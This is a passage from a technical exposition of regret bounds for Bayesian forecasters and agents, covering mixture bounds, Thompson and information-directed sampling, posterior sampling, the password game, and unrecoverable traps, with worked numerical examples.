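The first line holds because w(μ) μ(x) is one term of a sum with no negative terms, and taking logarithms gives the second. Kakade, Seeger and Foster, in *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*, note that the argument works for any finite or countable class. With 16 equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture loses at most 4 bits more than the best of them, however long the sequence is. The proof assumes nothing about the source of the data, so a Bayesian method has a guarantee on every sequence without relying on the minimax theorem.

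Ray Solomonoff's universal prior is the forecasting counterpart of the prior in AIXI, with the same weights 2^(−K(μ)). The mixture therefore loses at most K(μ) bits more than μ. Suppose the data really come from a μ with a 1,000-bit program. The expected excess loss is then the sum, over all steps, of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts of μ and those of the mixture, and this sum cannot exceed 1,000 bits. For binary data, a forecast that is off by more than 0.1 costs at least 0.029 bits, so the mixture makes fewer than 35,000 such errors on average in an endless sequence. (Like AIXI, the mixture is uncomputable, and a different programming language would change the bound by a constant number of bits.)

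This guarantee is not uniform, since K(μ) has no upper limit over the class. Kakade and colleagues describe this kind of guarantee with a penalised regret, which is the regret relative to μ minus log₂(1/w(μ)). For a countable class, the mixture's penalised regret is never positive. They use penalised regret for classes in which ordinary minimax regret is infinite, such as normal distributions with variance 1 and any real mean. They prove that the Bayesian strategy is exactly minimax for penalised regret in Gaussian regression, where the forecaster estimates an unknown function from noisy values. A worst-case standard can therefore include a prior, which sets how much regret to tolerate in each environment.

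### Regret as the capacity of a channel

The mixture bound can be far too pessimistic. If two coins land heads with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, ten flips barely distinguish them, and a forecaster that does not know which coin it has loses much less than 1 bit. The redundancy-capacity theorem gives the exact price. Let X be the data and D(μ‖Q) the expected excess loss of a forecaster Q when μ is true. Then

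min over Q of max over μ of D(μ‖Q) = max over w of I(μ; X).

Here I(μ; X) is the mutual information, the expected number of bits that the data provide about a hypothesis drawn from w. The right-hand side is the capacity of an imaginary communication channel that takes a hypothesis and produces data. This capacity is less than a thousandth of a bit for the two coins, and the full 4 bits for 16 hypotheses that the data eventually distinguish with certainty.

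*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) outlines a short proof. The worst-case expected regret equals the largest average over priors, and the minimax theorem lets the prior come first. For a fixed prior,

Σ w(μ) D(μ‖Q) = I(μ; X) + D(ξ‖Q),

and the last term is never negative and vanishes when Q is the mixture ξ. The best forecaster for each prior is therefore its mixture, and its average regret is exactly the mutual information. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the theorem to Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko and proves it for data with finitely many possible values. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) has a similar equality for the loss on just the next observation of a Markov chain.

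*Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) cites a stronger theorem by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder, which shows that no forecaster can do much better than the capacity except on a small share of the hypotheses, as measured by the least favourable prior. The worst case is therefore not determined by a few unusual hypotheses.

A coin with unknown bias shows how the choice of prior affects the worst case. Let the forecaster see n = 100 flips, and measure its regret against the bias that fits the sequence best in hindsight. A uniform prior on the bias makes all 101 possible counts of heads equally likely. A sequence with k heads therefore gets probability 1/101 divided by the number of such sequences, and the regret is

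log₂ 101 + log₂ (probability of k heads in 100 flips when the bias is k/100).

The second term is at most zero, and it equals zero when every flip gives the same side. So the worst regret is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). After k heads in t flips, it gives heads the probability (k + ½)/(t + 1), while the uniform prior gives (k + 1)/(t + 2). Its regret over n flips is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, or about 4.3 bits for 100 flips. It puts more weight than the uniform mixture on extreme biases, where the uniform mixture does worst, so its regret is slightly higher on balanced sequences.

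| Forecaster | Regret on 100 heads | Regret on 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 6.66 bits | 3.01 bits |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 4.15 bits | 3.65 bits |
| Shtarkov's minimax forecaster | 3.72 bits | 3.72 bits |

Yuri Shtarkov's forecaster, in the last row, gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any bias gives it, so its regret is the same on every sequence. Because probabilities add up to 1, any other forecaster must give some sequence a lower probability, and its regret on that sequence is higher. The theorem instead concerns expected regret for a fixed bias, which is a little easier to keep low. The minimax expected regret for 100 flips is about 3 bits, which is also the most information 100 flips can give about the bias.

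*Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) states that the minimax redundancy for an m-sided die grows as (m − 1)/2 · log T over T throws, so regret per throw tends to zero. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) contrasts coin flips with the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. The capacity of this class grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The set of all deterministic sequences has a capacity of the same order, so no forecaster can make its regret per step tend to zero uniformly over either class.

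### From forecasting to acting

Forecasting is the easiest case because a forecast does not change what the forecaster sees next. In the earlier example of a password of 20 binary digits, a forecaster that watches someone type the password loses at most 20 bits in total and sees every digit however good its forecasts are. An agent that has to find the password by guessing needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Each failure rules out only one of about a million candidates, so the first attempt yields about 0.00002 bits.

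The mixture bound still applies to this agent's forecasts of its own observations. If its first 1,000 attempts fail, a Bayesian with a uniform prior has lost only about 0.0014 bits in predicting those failures, so the agent's forecasts are nearly perfect even though it has earned no reward. Xu (2026), in *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, explains that an agent's actions change the experiment, whereas in classical estimation the experiment is fixed before any data arrive. A regret bound for an acting agent therefore needs some measure of how much regret the agent incurs for each bit of information it gains.

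### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, introduced such a measure for agents with a prior over bandits. Let A* be the best action, which the agent does not know. Given the history, let rₜ be the agent's expected regret in round t, and let Iₜ be the expected information about A* that the round provides. The information ratio is

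Γₜ = rₜ² / Iₜ.

Regret is squared because telling apart two levers whose success rates differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials. Each pull gives on the order of Δ² bits of information, and pulling the worse lever adds Δ to the expected regret, so squared regret per bit stays about the same for any Δ.

Suppose that Γₜ never exceeds some number Γ. Then rₜ ≤ √(Γ Iₜ), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for the expected total over T rounds,

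Σ rₜ ≤ √Γ · Σ √Iₜ ≤ √(Γ T · Σ Iₜ).

The agent cannot learn more about A* than there is to know, so the expected sum of the Iₜ is at most the entropy H(A*) of the prior distribution of the best action. This gives the bound

Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ H(A*) T).

It remains to bound Γ. Russo and Van Roy do this for Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the current probability p(a) that it is best. Write d(a, b) for the amount by which the expected reward of a would rise if the agent learned that b was best. The expected regret is then Σ p(a) d(a, a). With k actions and rewards between 0 and 1,

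(Σ p(a) d(a, a))² ≤ k Σ p(a)² d(a, a)² ≤ k Σ p(a) p(b) d(a, b)² ≤ (k/2) · Iₜ.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second adds terms that cannot be negative. The third uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the squared difference between two expected rewards by half the divergence between the distributions of what the agent would observe. So if learning that an action is the best would greatly raise its expected reward, trying that action must be informative. Together, these steps show that the information ratio of Thompson sampling is at most k/2, with information measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

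For 10 levers, 10,000 rounds and a prior under which each lever is equally likely to be best, the entropy H(A*) is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. The bound is √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000), or about 339 rewards, which is 3.4 per cent of the number of rounds. A more informative prior lowers the bound. If one lever has probability 0.91 of being best and the other nine have 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.50 nats and the bound to about 158 rewards.

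Richer feedback also reduces the regret an agent incurs per bit of information. If the agent sees the rewards of all levers after each round, the ratio is at most ½ however many levers there are, and the regret bound with a uniform prior becomes 107. If expected reward is a linear function of d known features of each action, the ratio is at most d/2, even with thousands of actions. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) extends the method to agents with M objectives and bounds the ratio by a constant times the number of actions times M.

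Poor feedback can force an agent to incur more regret to get information, or make the information unobtainable. Lattimore and Szepesvári cite a classification of finite partial monitoring games into four types. Over n rounds, minimax regret is zero in trivial games, grows as √n in easy games and as n^(2/3) in hard games, and is proportional to n in hopeless games. Ignoring constants, regret over 10,000 rounds is 100 in easy games, 464 in hard games and 10,000 in hopeless games. Two games with the same number of actions have the same limit on H(A*) but can belong to different types.

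### From an average over priors to a worst case

The figure of 339 bounds the average regret over a prior, and it holds for every prior because the ratio is always at most k/2 and H(A*) is at most ln k. The minimax theorem therefore turns it into a worst-case bound, so some policy for 10 levers has regret of at most 339 in every environment, even if an adversary fixes the rewards in advance.

Lattimore and Szepesvári removed the logarithm by replacing entropy with a measure of uncertainty built from the square roots of the probabilities p(a). This gives the bound √(2kn), which is 447 for 10 levers. It is tighter than the entropy bound √(½ k n ln k) only when there are 55 or more levers.

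*Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020) gives an explicit policy, which duality alone does not do. Mirror descent is a family of algorithms that keep a probability for each action and adjust them after every round, without a prior over environments. With suitable loss estimates and enough exploration, its regret against an adversary satisfies the same bound that the information ratio gives for Bayesian regret.

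Thompson sampling can incur too much regret for the information it gains. In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), Russo and Van Roy propose choosing, in every round, the distribution over actions that minimises the information ratio. Suppose that one of ten levers gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.5. An eleventh lever never gives a reward but displays the number of the best one. Thompson sampling never pulls the eleventh lever, because it cannot be the best. Information-directed sampling pulls it with probability about 0.17 in each round, so it finds the best lever after about six rounds, with a total regret of about one reward.

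The method looks only one round ahead, so it is a heuristic substitute for the Bayes-optimal policy. But its ratio never exceeds that of Thompson sampling, so all the bounds above apply to it. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, it also outperformed Thompson sampling on ordinary bandits, where Thompson sampling is already very effective.

### What too little information costs

The bounds so far limit how much regret an agent needs to accept. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, asked how much regret is unavoidable for an agent that collects only a limited amount of information. Their main tool is Fano's inequality, which limits how often one can identify the right option among K with too few bits. Take K equally likely candidates for the best decision, any two of which differ in expected reward by at least ε. If the agent's history contains I bits about which is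 best, its Bayesian regret over T rounds is at least

½ T ε (1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K).

With 1,024 candidates, a difference of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, an agent that has collected 4 bits loses at least 250 rewards.

From this they derive that if the agent collects at most R bits, with R no larger than log K, its regret under the worst prior is at least of order √(KT log K / R). For Thompson sampling with R bits, they prove an upper bound of order log K · √(KT/R), which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(log K). Both bounds double when the number of bits falls to a quarter. This is compatible with Russo and Van Roy's bound, where regret rises with the entropy H(A*), because H(A*) counts the bits the agent lacks at the start, while R counts the bits it obtains.

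Bits from outside can therefore replace bits that an agent would otherwise gain by making mistakes. Shufaro and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions, which a small language model could answer itself or pass to a larger one for a penalty of 0.1. They chose between the models by using the small model's probabilities for the four answers to estimate the information at stake. With Gemma 2B as the small model and half the questions going to the large one, regret over 200 questions was 38, compared with 44.5 when the choice was random. When 90 per cent went to the large model, regret was 26 with their method and 27 with random choice. The theory assumes that outside information is available regardless of what the agent has done so far, and it measures information relative to a prior.

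Two papers from 2026 use priors chosen to be hard for the agent to prove lower bounds on minimax regret:

- *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) hides a random half of K levers as the better ones. Over a long enough horizon, any algorithm with close to minimax regret must collect information in proportion to K. An algorithm with little memory can do so only if it revises its plan often.
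- *The Price of Hidden Curvature* (2026) studies convex functions in many dimensions under a Gaussian prior that makes each query uninformative. Every learner then has regret of at least order d^(4/3) √n over long horizons. Linear functions, a special case, force only d√n.

### Information-directed sampling without a prior

Duality and mirror descent give worst-case bounds, but they lose the main attraction of information-directed sampling, its ability to adapt to what the agent has already learned. That ability is hard to keep because both parts of the information ratio are averages over a posterior. If the environment was not drawn from the prior, these averages may be poor measures of the agent's actual regret and of how much it is learning.

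*Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling* (Neu, Papini and Schwartz, 2024) starts from two existing theories, Russo and Van Roy's and one that Dylan Foster and co-authors published in 2021. The second theory replaces the information ratio with a decision-estimation coefficient, which also weighs regret against information but takes the worst case over all models in the class, including those that the data have made implausible. That theory therefore guarantees low regret in every environment, but its algorithm can be too cautious when a problem is easy.

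Neu and colleagues keep a distribution over models and change how it is updated. The weight of a model θ is proportional to

prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η × exp(−λ × total loss of the best actions under θ),

where η is a constant of order 1 and λ is small, about 1/√T in the worst case. With η = 1 and λ = 0 this is Bayes' theorem. The last factor favours models in which the agent could do well. Suppose two models fit the data equally well, but the best action loses 0.2 per round under one and 0.5 under the other. With λ = 0.01, the first model has 1.35 times the weight of the second after 100 rounds.

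This optimism matters because a Bayesian agent may neglect an action that looks unpromising under its prior. Neglecting it adds little regret on average but a lot in environments where the action is good. The extra factor keeps enough weight on those environments for the agent to test them. The algorithm then minimises an information ratio computed from the adjusted distribution. Its regret bound holds for every true model, provided that model belongs to the class, and improves when the best policy has low losses.

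Schwartz, Flynn and Neu (2025), in *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling*, applied this to linear bandits with d features, of which only s matter. Earlier algorithms with worst-case guarantees had regret of order √(sdT), which is better over long horizons, or (sT)^(2/3), which is better over short ones. Bayesian information-directed sampling was known to achieve the better of the two rates at any horizon, but only on average over its prior. Schwartz and colleagues proved the same for the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features, 2 of them relevant, the two rates are 1,414 and 737 after 10,000 rounds, and about 45,000 and 74,000 after ten million. Their short-horizon rate holds only if some best action uses no more than s features, and the agent has to know s.

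The new version also changes the optimistic factor. The 2024 factor favours every model with low achievable losses, including models in which all actions do well and there is nothing to gain by exploring. The new factor favours models under which the agent's past actions have high regret. Like regret in the windfall example, it does not depend on rewards the agent cannot influence.

Xu extends the worst-case use of information to agents whose observations and losses may depend on the whole history. The analyst first chooses which information to count in a bound, such as the identity of the best action or a description of the whole environment. This choice can determine whether an algorithm works. GP-UCB, a popular method, picks the action with the highest total of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. In the versions Xu examines, the bonus depends on how much the data could reveal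 about the entire reward function.

For any α between 0 and ¼, Xu constructs a problem with minimax regret of order T^(1−α) at infinitely many horizons, while GP-UCB's regret at those horizons is proportional to T. With α = 0.2 and a million rounds, GP-UCB's regret is about 16 times the minimax regret, ignoring constants. The problem contains many low-value actions that the agent could ignore with little added regret. Since there is a lot to learn about them, they inflate the bonus, and GP-UCB keeps trying them. An algorithm that counts only information about which action in a suitable finite set is best achieves the minimax rate.

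## Does an agent that maximises expected utility learn its environment, and how fast?

A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over its prior, but it acts in only one environment, where its regret can be high even if its average regret is low. Suppose the class of environments is countable and contains the true one, and the prior gives every member positive weight. Then a sufficiently patient Bayes-optimal agent learns its environment if some agent could learn every environment in the class. How long this takes is harder to bound, because an agent may have to give up reward to get evidence that a forecaster receives without any such loss.

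### The equivalence theorem

Take utilities between 0 and 1, a countable class H, a prior with w(μ) > 0 for every μ in H, and a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount rate. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that

As γ → 1, the Bayesian regret B(π_γ, w) tends to 0 if and only if the regret R(π_γ, μ) tends to 0 for each environment μ in H.

For one direction, recall that Bayesian regret is the sum of the terms w(μ) R(π_γ, μ), none of which is negative. Each term is therefore at most the whole sum, and dividing by the weight gives

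R(π_γ, μ) ≤ B(π_γ, w) / w(μ).

The weight does not change with γ, so if Bayesian regret vanishes, regret in μ vanishes too.

For the other direction, suppose that regret vanishes in each environment. Number the environments and pick any ε > 0. Since the weights add up to 1, there is some N such that the environments after the first N have a total weight below ε/2. Regret never exceeds 1, so these environments contribute less than ε/2 to the average. Since N is finite, the agent's regret is below ε/2 in all of the first N environments once γ is close enough to 1. Bayesian regret is then below ε.

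Bayes-optimal policies therefore learn every learnable class. If H is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret in each environment, so by the theorem its Bayesian regret vanishes. The Bayes-optimal policies have Bayesian regret at least as low, so theirs vanishes too. By the converse, their regret vanishes in each environment.

Many classes of environments satisfy the hypothesis that H is learnable. *Performance guarantees* lists classes of bandits, and classes of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. It also proves that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset is. The proof puts the environments in a numbered list and, for each γ, uses a policy that learns the first n of them, with n growing slowly enough as γ approaches 1. Bayes-optimal policies therefore learn the class with passwords of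 every length, even though no uniform regret bound for that class tends to zero.

The agent's prior must give the true environment positive probability. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this condition by its common name, a "grain of truth", and note that it is enough to make Bayesian predictions converge to the truth. Acting well also requires the class of environments to be learnable, and some classes with irreversible mistakes are not. In an uncountable class, a prior can give every environment probability zero, as a uniform prior on a lever's success rate does, and then it is impossible to divide by the true environment's prior probability.

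### What a small prior weight costs

The inequality R ≤ B/w also holds at any fixed γ, so it gives a numerical bound. The table applies it to an agent with a Bayesian regret of 0.01. The middle column gives the mixture bound for a forecaster, log₂(1/w), for comparison.

| Prior weight of the true environment | Forecaster's extra loss, at most | Agent's regret, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.02 |
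| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 10 |

Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so the last two bounds are uninformative. To guarantee a regret of 0.02 in an environment of weight 0.001, the agent would need a Bayesian regret of 0.00002, which is 500 times lower. If Bayesian regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the horizon, as it is for many bandits, the horizon would need to be 250,000 times as long.

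Dividing Bayesian regret by an environment's prior probability can give the exact regret in that environment, even for a Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky lever always gives either 0 or 1, and the prior probability that it gives 1 is 0.001. A single pull would reveal which, but the agent would probably lose 0.5 in reward. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy never pulls the risky lever. Its regret is 0 if that lever is bad and 0.5 if it is good, so its Bayesian regret is 0.0005. Dividing this by 0.001 gives exactly 0.5, the regret when the lever is good.

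A forecaster that watched someone else pull the good lever would lose 10 bits on the first payment, to which it had assigned probability 0.001, and nothing afterwards. The agent never pulls the lever, so it sees no payment and the weight of the true hypothesis stays at 0.001. Testing the lever is worthwhile only if the agent is patient enough that its effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 999 steps, close to the inverse of the prior weight. At γ = 0.9995 the agent pulls the risky lever once, and its regret is 0 if the lever is good and 0.00025 if it is bad.

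### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved an older form of the result that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class. He calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. He showed that if a countable class admits self-optimising policies, then the Bayes-optimal policies are self-optimising for any prior that gives every environment positive weight.

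His proof uses the two arguments above, with a fixed lifetime of m steps in place of discounting. It also gives a rate. If some policy loses at most Δ(m) in total reward in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most Δ(m)/w(μ) in μ. One can therefore bound the Bayes-optimal policy's loss by analysing a simple, crude policy, even though the Bayes-optimal policy's own behaviour is hard to describe.

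Hutter does this for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. The crude policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. The random phase is about m^(−1/3) of the lifetime, and the estimation errors are of the same order. With a million steps, the agent explores for about 10,000, and each source of loss is of the order of 1 per cent, ignoring constants that depend on the process. For a finite class of such processes, the Bayes-optimal policy's average loss per step is also at most m^(−1/3) times a constant that includes 1/w(μ).

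This theorem and the equivalence theorem both allow a different policy for each horizon. Hutter also proved a version for a single agent over time, comparing its expected future reward at step k with the best it could still get. The relevant weight is now the posterior weight of the true environment, and the inequality would be useless if this weight tended to zero. But under the true environment, the expected value of the inverse posterior weight never increases from one step to the next. Such a non-negative quantity converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the posterior weight stays above some positive number.

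Hutter's version for a single agent requires policies that can approach the best future value after any history of actions. He obtains such policies for ergodic decision processes when the effective horizon grows without limit, for example with discount weights 1/k², but not with geometric discounting at a fixed γ. In the two-lever example, the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 discounts the future as steeply after a million steps as at the start, and it keeps avoiding the risky lever. The claim that Bayes-optimal policies learn is therefore about agents becoming more patient, not about one agent of fixed patience taking more steps.

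### Posterior sampling

Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable, because the planner must take into account how each possible observation would change its beliefs and later choices. Posterior sampling avoids this by acting optimally for one hypothesis at a time. It extends Thompson sampling from bandits to environments in which actions have lasting effects. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, studied it for Markov decision processes that restart after every episode of H steps. The agent starts with a prior over processes and repeats four steps:

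1. Draw one process Mₖ from the current posterior.
2. Compute a policy πₖ that is optimal for Mₖ.
3. Follow πₖ for the whole episode.
4. Update the posterior using the observed transitions and rewards.

The agent explores because the draws vary. While it is uncertain whether a corridor leads to a reward, some draws put a reward at the end, and in those episodes the agent goes there. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and the agent explores less, without any explicit schedule.

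The analysis relies on one observation. Given the history, the true process M* and the sample Mₖ have the same distribution, because the agent draws Mₖ from its posterior for M*. Best(M*) and Best(Mₖ) therefore have the same expectation, and since πₖ is optimal for Mₖ,

E[Best(M*) − V(πₖ, M*)] = E[V(πₖ, Mₖ) − V(πₖ, M*)].

The left side is the expected regret in the episode, which depends on the unknown optimal policy. The right side compares the same policy in two processes, and depends only on how their rewards and transitions differ at the states the agent visits. When this difference is large, the agent is collecting data where its model is poor, so the difference cannot stay large for long.

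For an environment with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, Osband and colleagues proved a Bayesian regret bound of order S√(AH³K), ignoring logarithms, that holds for every prior. Whether vanilla posterior sampling achieves the best possible rate remained unknown until Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of order √(SAH³K) plus a term that grows only logarithmically with K. Their bound holds for any prior, including those under which observing one transition changes the agent's beliefs about all the others. No algorithm can improve on this rate for every prior when transition probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode.

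For 10 states, 4 actions and a million episodes of 20 steps each, the older bound is 9 per cent of the total number of steps and the new one is 3 per cent. These figures ignore constants, logarithms and the lower-order term.

The extra factor of √S came from estimating the transition probabilities. Estimating a distribution over S next states is harder than estimating one number, the expected future value of the next state. But the sampled process determines both the transitions and the future values, so standard bounds for a fixed value function do not apply directly. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled and the true process with the observed transition frequencies, which splits the error into three parts. Two parts each compare the frequencies with one of the processes, using that process's own future values, and require estimating only the expected value. The third depends on the difference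 between the two sets of future values, and Goo and Hong show that this difference is small enough in total to keep the extra √S out of the leading term.

### Posterior sampling in a single environment

These bounds are averages over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that they can hold even if the algorithm learns badly in some hard processes. Goo and Hong report that researchers have proved minimax worst-case regret bounds for modified algorithms, which add optimism to posterior sampling or act on a high quantile of the posterior instead of a single draw. For the unmodified algorithm, dividing Osband and colleagues' bound by a process's prior probability gives a bound for that process, provided the probability is positive.

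Bandits allow a more exact answer. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling over n rounds with k levers is at most 14√(nk) for every prior. This rate is the best possible. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied the regret when the true model has prior probability p, in the simplest case of two levers and two possible models. If the models satisfy a smoothness condition, the regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T/p). They also constructed a problem where the regret is at least of this order for p up to one half.

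In Liu and Li's problem, lever 2 pays with probability ½ in both models, so pulling it gives no information. Lever 1 pays with probability ½ + Δ in the true model and ½ − Δ in the false one. Suppose the true model has prior probability p = 0.001 and there are T = 1,000,000 rounds, for which they set Δ to about 0.011. The agent initially pulls lever 1 in only one round out of 1,000. A thousand pulls of lever 1 provide about 1 nat of evidence for the true model, and the agent needs nearly 7 to overcome prior odds of 999 to 1 against it. Pulling lever 1 throughout would earn about 11,000 more rewards than pulling lever 2 throughout, and the agent can miss a large part of that gain before it has enough evidence.

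Dividing a Bayesian bound by p would give √(T log(1/p)/p) in this case, which overstates the regret by a factor of only √(log(1/p)). A confident prior can reduce regret by as large a factor as it can increase it. If the true model has a large prior probability p, Liu and Li's bound is of order √((1 − p)T). Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is bounded by about 32 if the agent gives the true model a probability of 0.999, and by about 32,000 if it gives that model a probability of 0.001.

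Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, dropped the assumption of a Markov decision process. Their agent starts with a prior over any countable class of environments. It samples an environment from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon (long enough to cover most of the discounted weight), and then samples again. In every environment of the class, its expected future value converges to the best it could still get. If the agent can recover from mistakes and the discount function is well behaved, its total regret also grows more slowly than the number of steps. Leike and colleagues give no rates and think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes.

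This guarantee holds even at a fixed γ, where Bayes-optimal agents can fail. In the example with the safe and risky levers, the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 never pulls the risky lever, so it never learns whether that lever is good. Posterior sampling draws the hypothesis that the risky lever is good once in 1,000 draws on average, and it then pulls the lever and learns the truth.

Such persistence can also be wasteful. Leike and colleagues describe n equally likely bandits. In each, a known lever gives a reward of 1 − ε, and exactly one of n other levers gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.001 and 100 rounds, the Bayes-optimal policy stays with the known lever and loses 0.1 in total. Posterior sampling always pulls the lever that its sampled hypothesis favours, so it tries about 50 levers that give nothing in order to gain an extra 0.001 per round. Over a million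 rounds, the search would be worthwhile, because staying with the known lever would lose 1,000. The Bayes-optimal policy takes the number of remaining rounds into account, but posterior sampling does not.

### The password game

A Bayesian who cares about simplicity gives an environment with a K-bit description a weight of about 2^(−K), so dividing by the weight multiplies regret by 2^K. One might hope that this is an artefact of a crude inequality. A forecaster loses only K bits, and Russo and Van Roy's bound for bandits grows with the square root of the information the agent lacks. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers a natural target for environments without irreversible mistakes, a regret bound of the form

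C · K^a · D^b · T^c, with c < 1,

where D is the diameter, T is the time horizon, and C, a, b and c are constants. The password game rules it out.

In the game with 20 binary digits, the agent's state is the string it has typed so far. Once it has entered the right password, one action keeps it in the rewarding state and the other restarts the game. Every mistake is reversible. An agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps, since it may have to type 19 more digits to finish a wrong password and then the 20 digits of the right one. The game also has a short description, made up of the rules and 20 bits for the password.

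Yet the agent needs about 524,000 guesses on average, which take 10.5 million steps, and no policy does better. Posterior sampling with one draw per guess does equally well, because it draws only passwords it has not yet ruled out.

To refute the hoped-for bound, let the password have n digits and the horizon be T = 2^n steps. Each guess takes n steps, so the agent can try at most 2^n/n of the 2^n passwords, and it finds a random one with probability at most 1/n. Someone who knew the password would collect almost 2^n rewards. The agent's regret, averaged over passwords, is therefore at least about (1 − 1/n) · 2^n, and for some password it must be at least this high. But K is roughly n plus a constant and D is at most 2n − 1, so the bound is at most a polynomial in n times 2^(cn). Since c < 1, the bound falls below the actual regret once n is large enough, whatever C, a and b are.

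For example, with a 40-digit password and 80 bits for the rules, the bound D√(KT) is about 900 million at T = 2⁴⁰, but the regret exceeds a trillion for at least one password.

The 20-digit game doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because their bounds contain a large quantity that the hoped-for bound leaves out. For Markov decision processes, the regret bound of order DS√(AT) grows with the number of states, S. The game has about a million states, so the bound becomes informative only after roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ steps. Treating each password as a lever gives a bandit with 2²⁰ levers. Its information ratio under Thompson sampling can be as high as 524,288, so the regret per bit can be enormous even though the agent lacks only 20 bits.

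Every agent fails at the password game, so Kosoy blames the way theorists usually define frequentist guarantees rather than the agent. A better guarantee would have to distinguish short descriptions that an agent can discover piece by piece from those that it can only guess whole. One attempt, *Dimensional regret without resets*, bounds the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling in environments where the agent cannot lose long-term value. Its bound depends on dimensions of the hypothesis class instead of the numbers of states and actions. One of these dimensions measures the longest possible sequence of observations in which each could still reveal something that the earlier ones left open. This dimension can be small for a class with a simple structure, even when there are many states. It is about a million for 20-digit binary passwords, because ruling out one password gives no information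 about which of the others is right.

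## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone?

In the password game, an agent can always start again after a wrong guess, so a patient enough agent finds the password. Other mistakes, called traps, are actions that permanently reduce the value an agent can achieve. Two environments in which different actions are traps are enough to make a class unlearnable.

### Two buttons

An agent must press one of two buttons, A or B. One gives reward 1 forever and the other gives reward 0 forever, and the agent cannot know beforehand which is which. Let X be the environment in which A gives reward 1, and Y the environment in which B does.

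No policy has worst-case regret below ½ at any γ, as in Hutter's pair of environments with first actions α and β. The table compares three policies under a prior of 0.9 on X.

| Policy | Regret in X | Regret in Y | Worst-case regret | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0.1** |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Press B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

A Bayesian agent with good reason to give X a probability of 0.9 presses A and expects a utility of 0.9. An agent following the minimax policy tosses a coin and expects 0.5. Averaging is therefore still a sensible way to choose here, although no policy can guarantee low regret in both environments. But the Bayesian agent doesn't learn either. Its regret is 0.1 at every γ, and by the equivalence theorem it could vanish only if the class were learnable.

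*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a version in which the agent earns a reward of 1 per step until it takes the wrong action, and 0 from then on. Any algorithm's total regret then grows in proportion to the horizon in at least one of the two environments. AIXI's hypothesis class contains both environments, so no agent can learn the whole class.

Regret also depends on whether the uncertainty is about which environment the agent is in or comes from chance within a single environment. Suppose there is only one environment, which tosses a hidden fair coin to decide which button is good. Every policy then has value ½, as it does under a prior of 0.5 on X. But the agent's regret is 0 instead of ½, because even an agent that knew this environment could not predict the coin.

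### A fear that no evidence can correct

A Bayesian agent has more trouble when it can avoid a suspect action altogether. Suppose its routine gives a reward of 0.9 per step. A new action would raise this to 0.905 forever if harmless, but the agent assigns a 1 per cent probability to the action being ruinous and reducing the reward to 0 forever. The expected reward from trying it is 0.99 × 0.905, or about 0.896 per step, which is less than 0.9, so the agent never tries it. It therefore gets no evidence about the action, and its 1 per cent estimate never changes.

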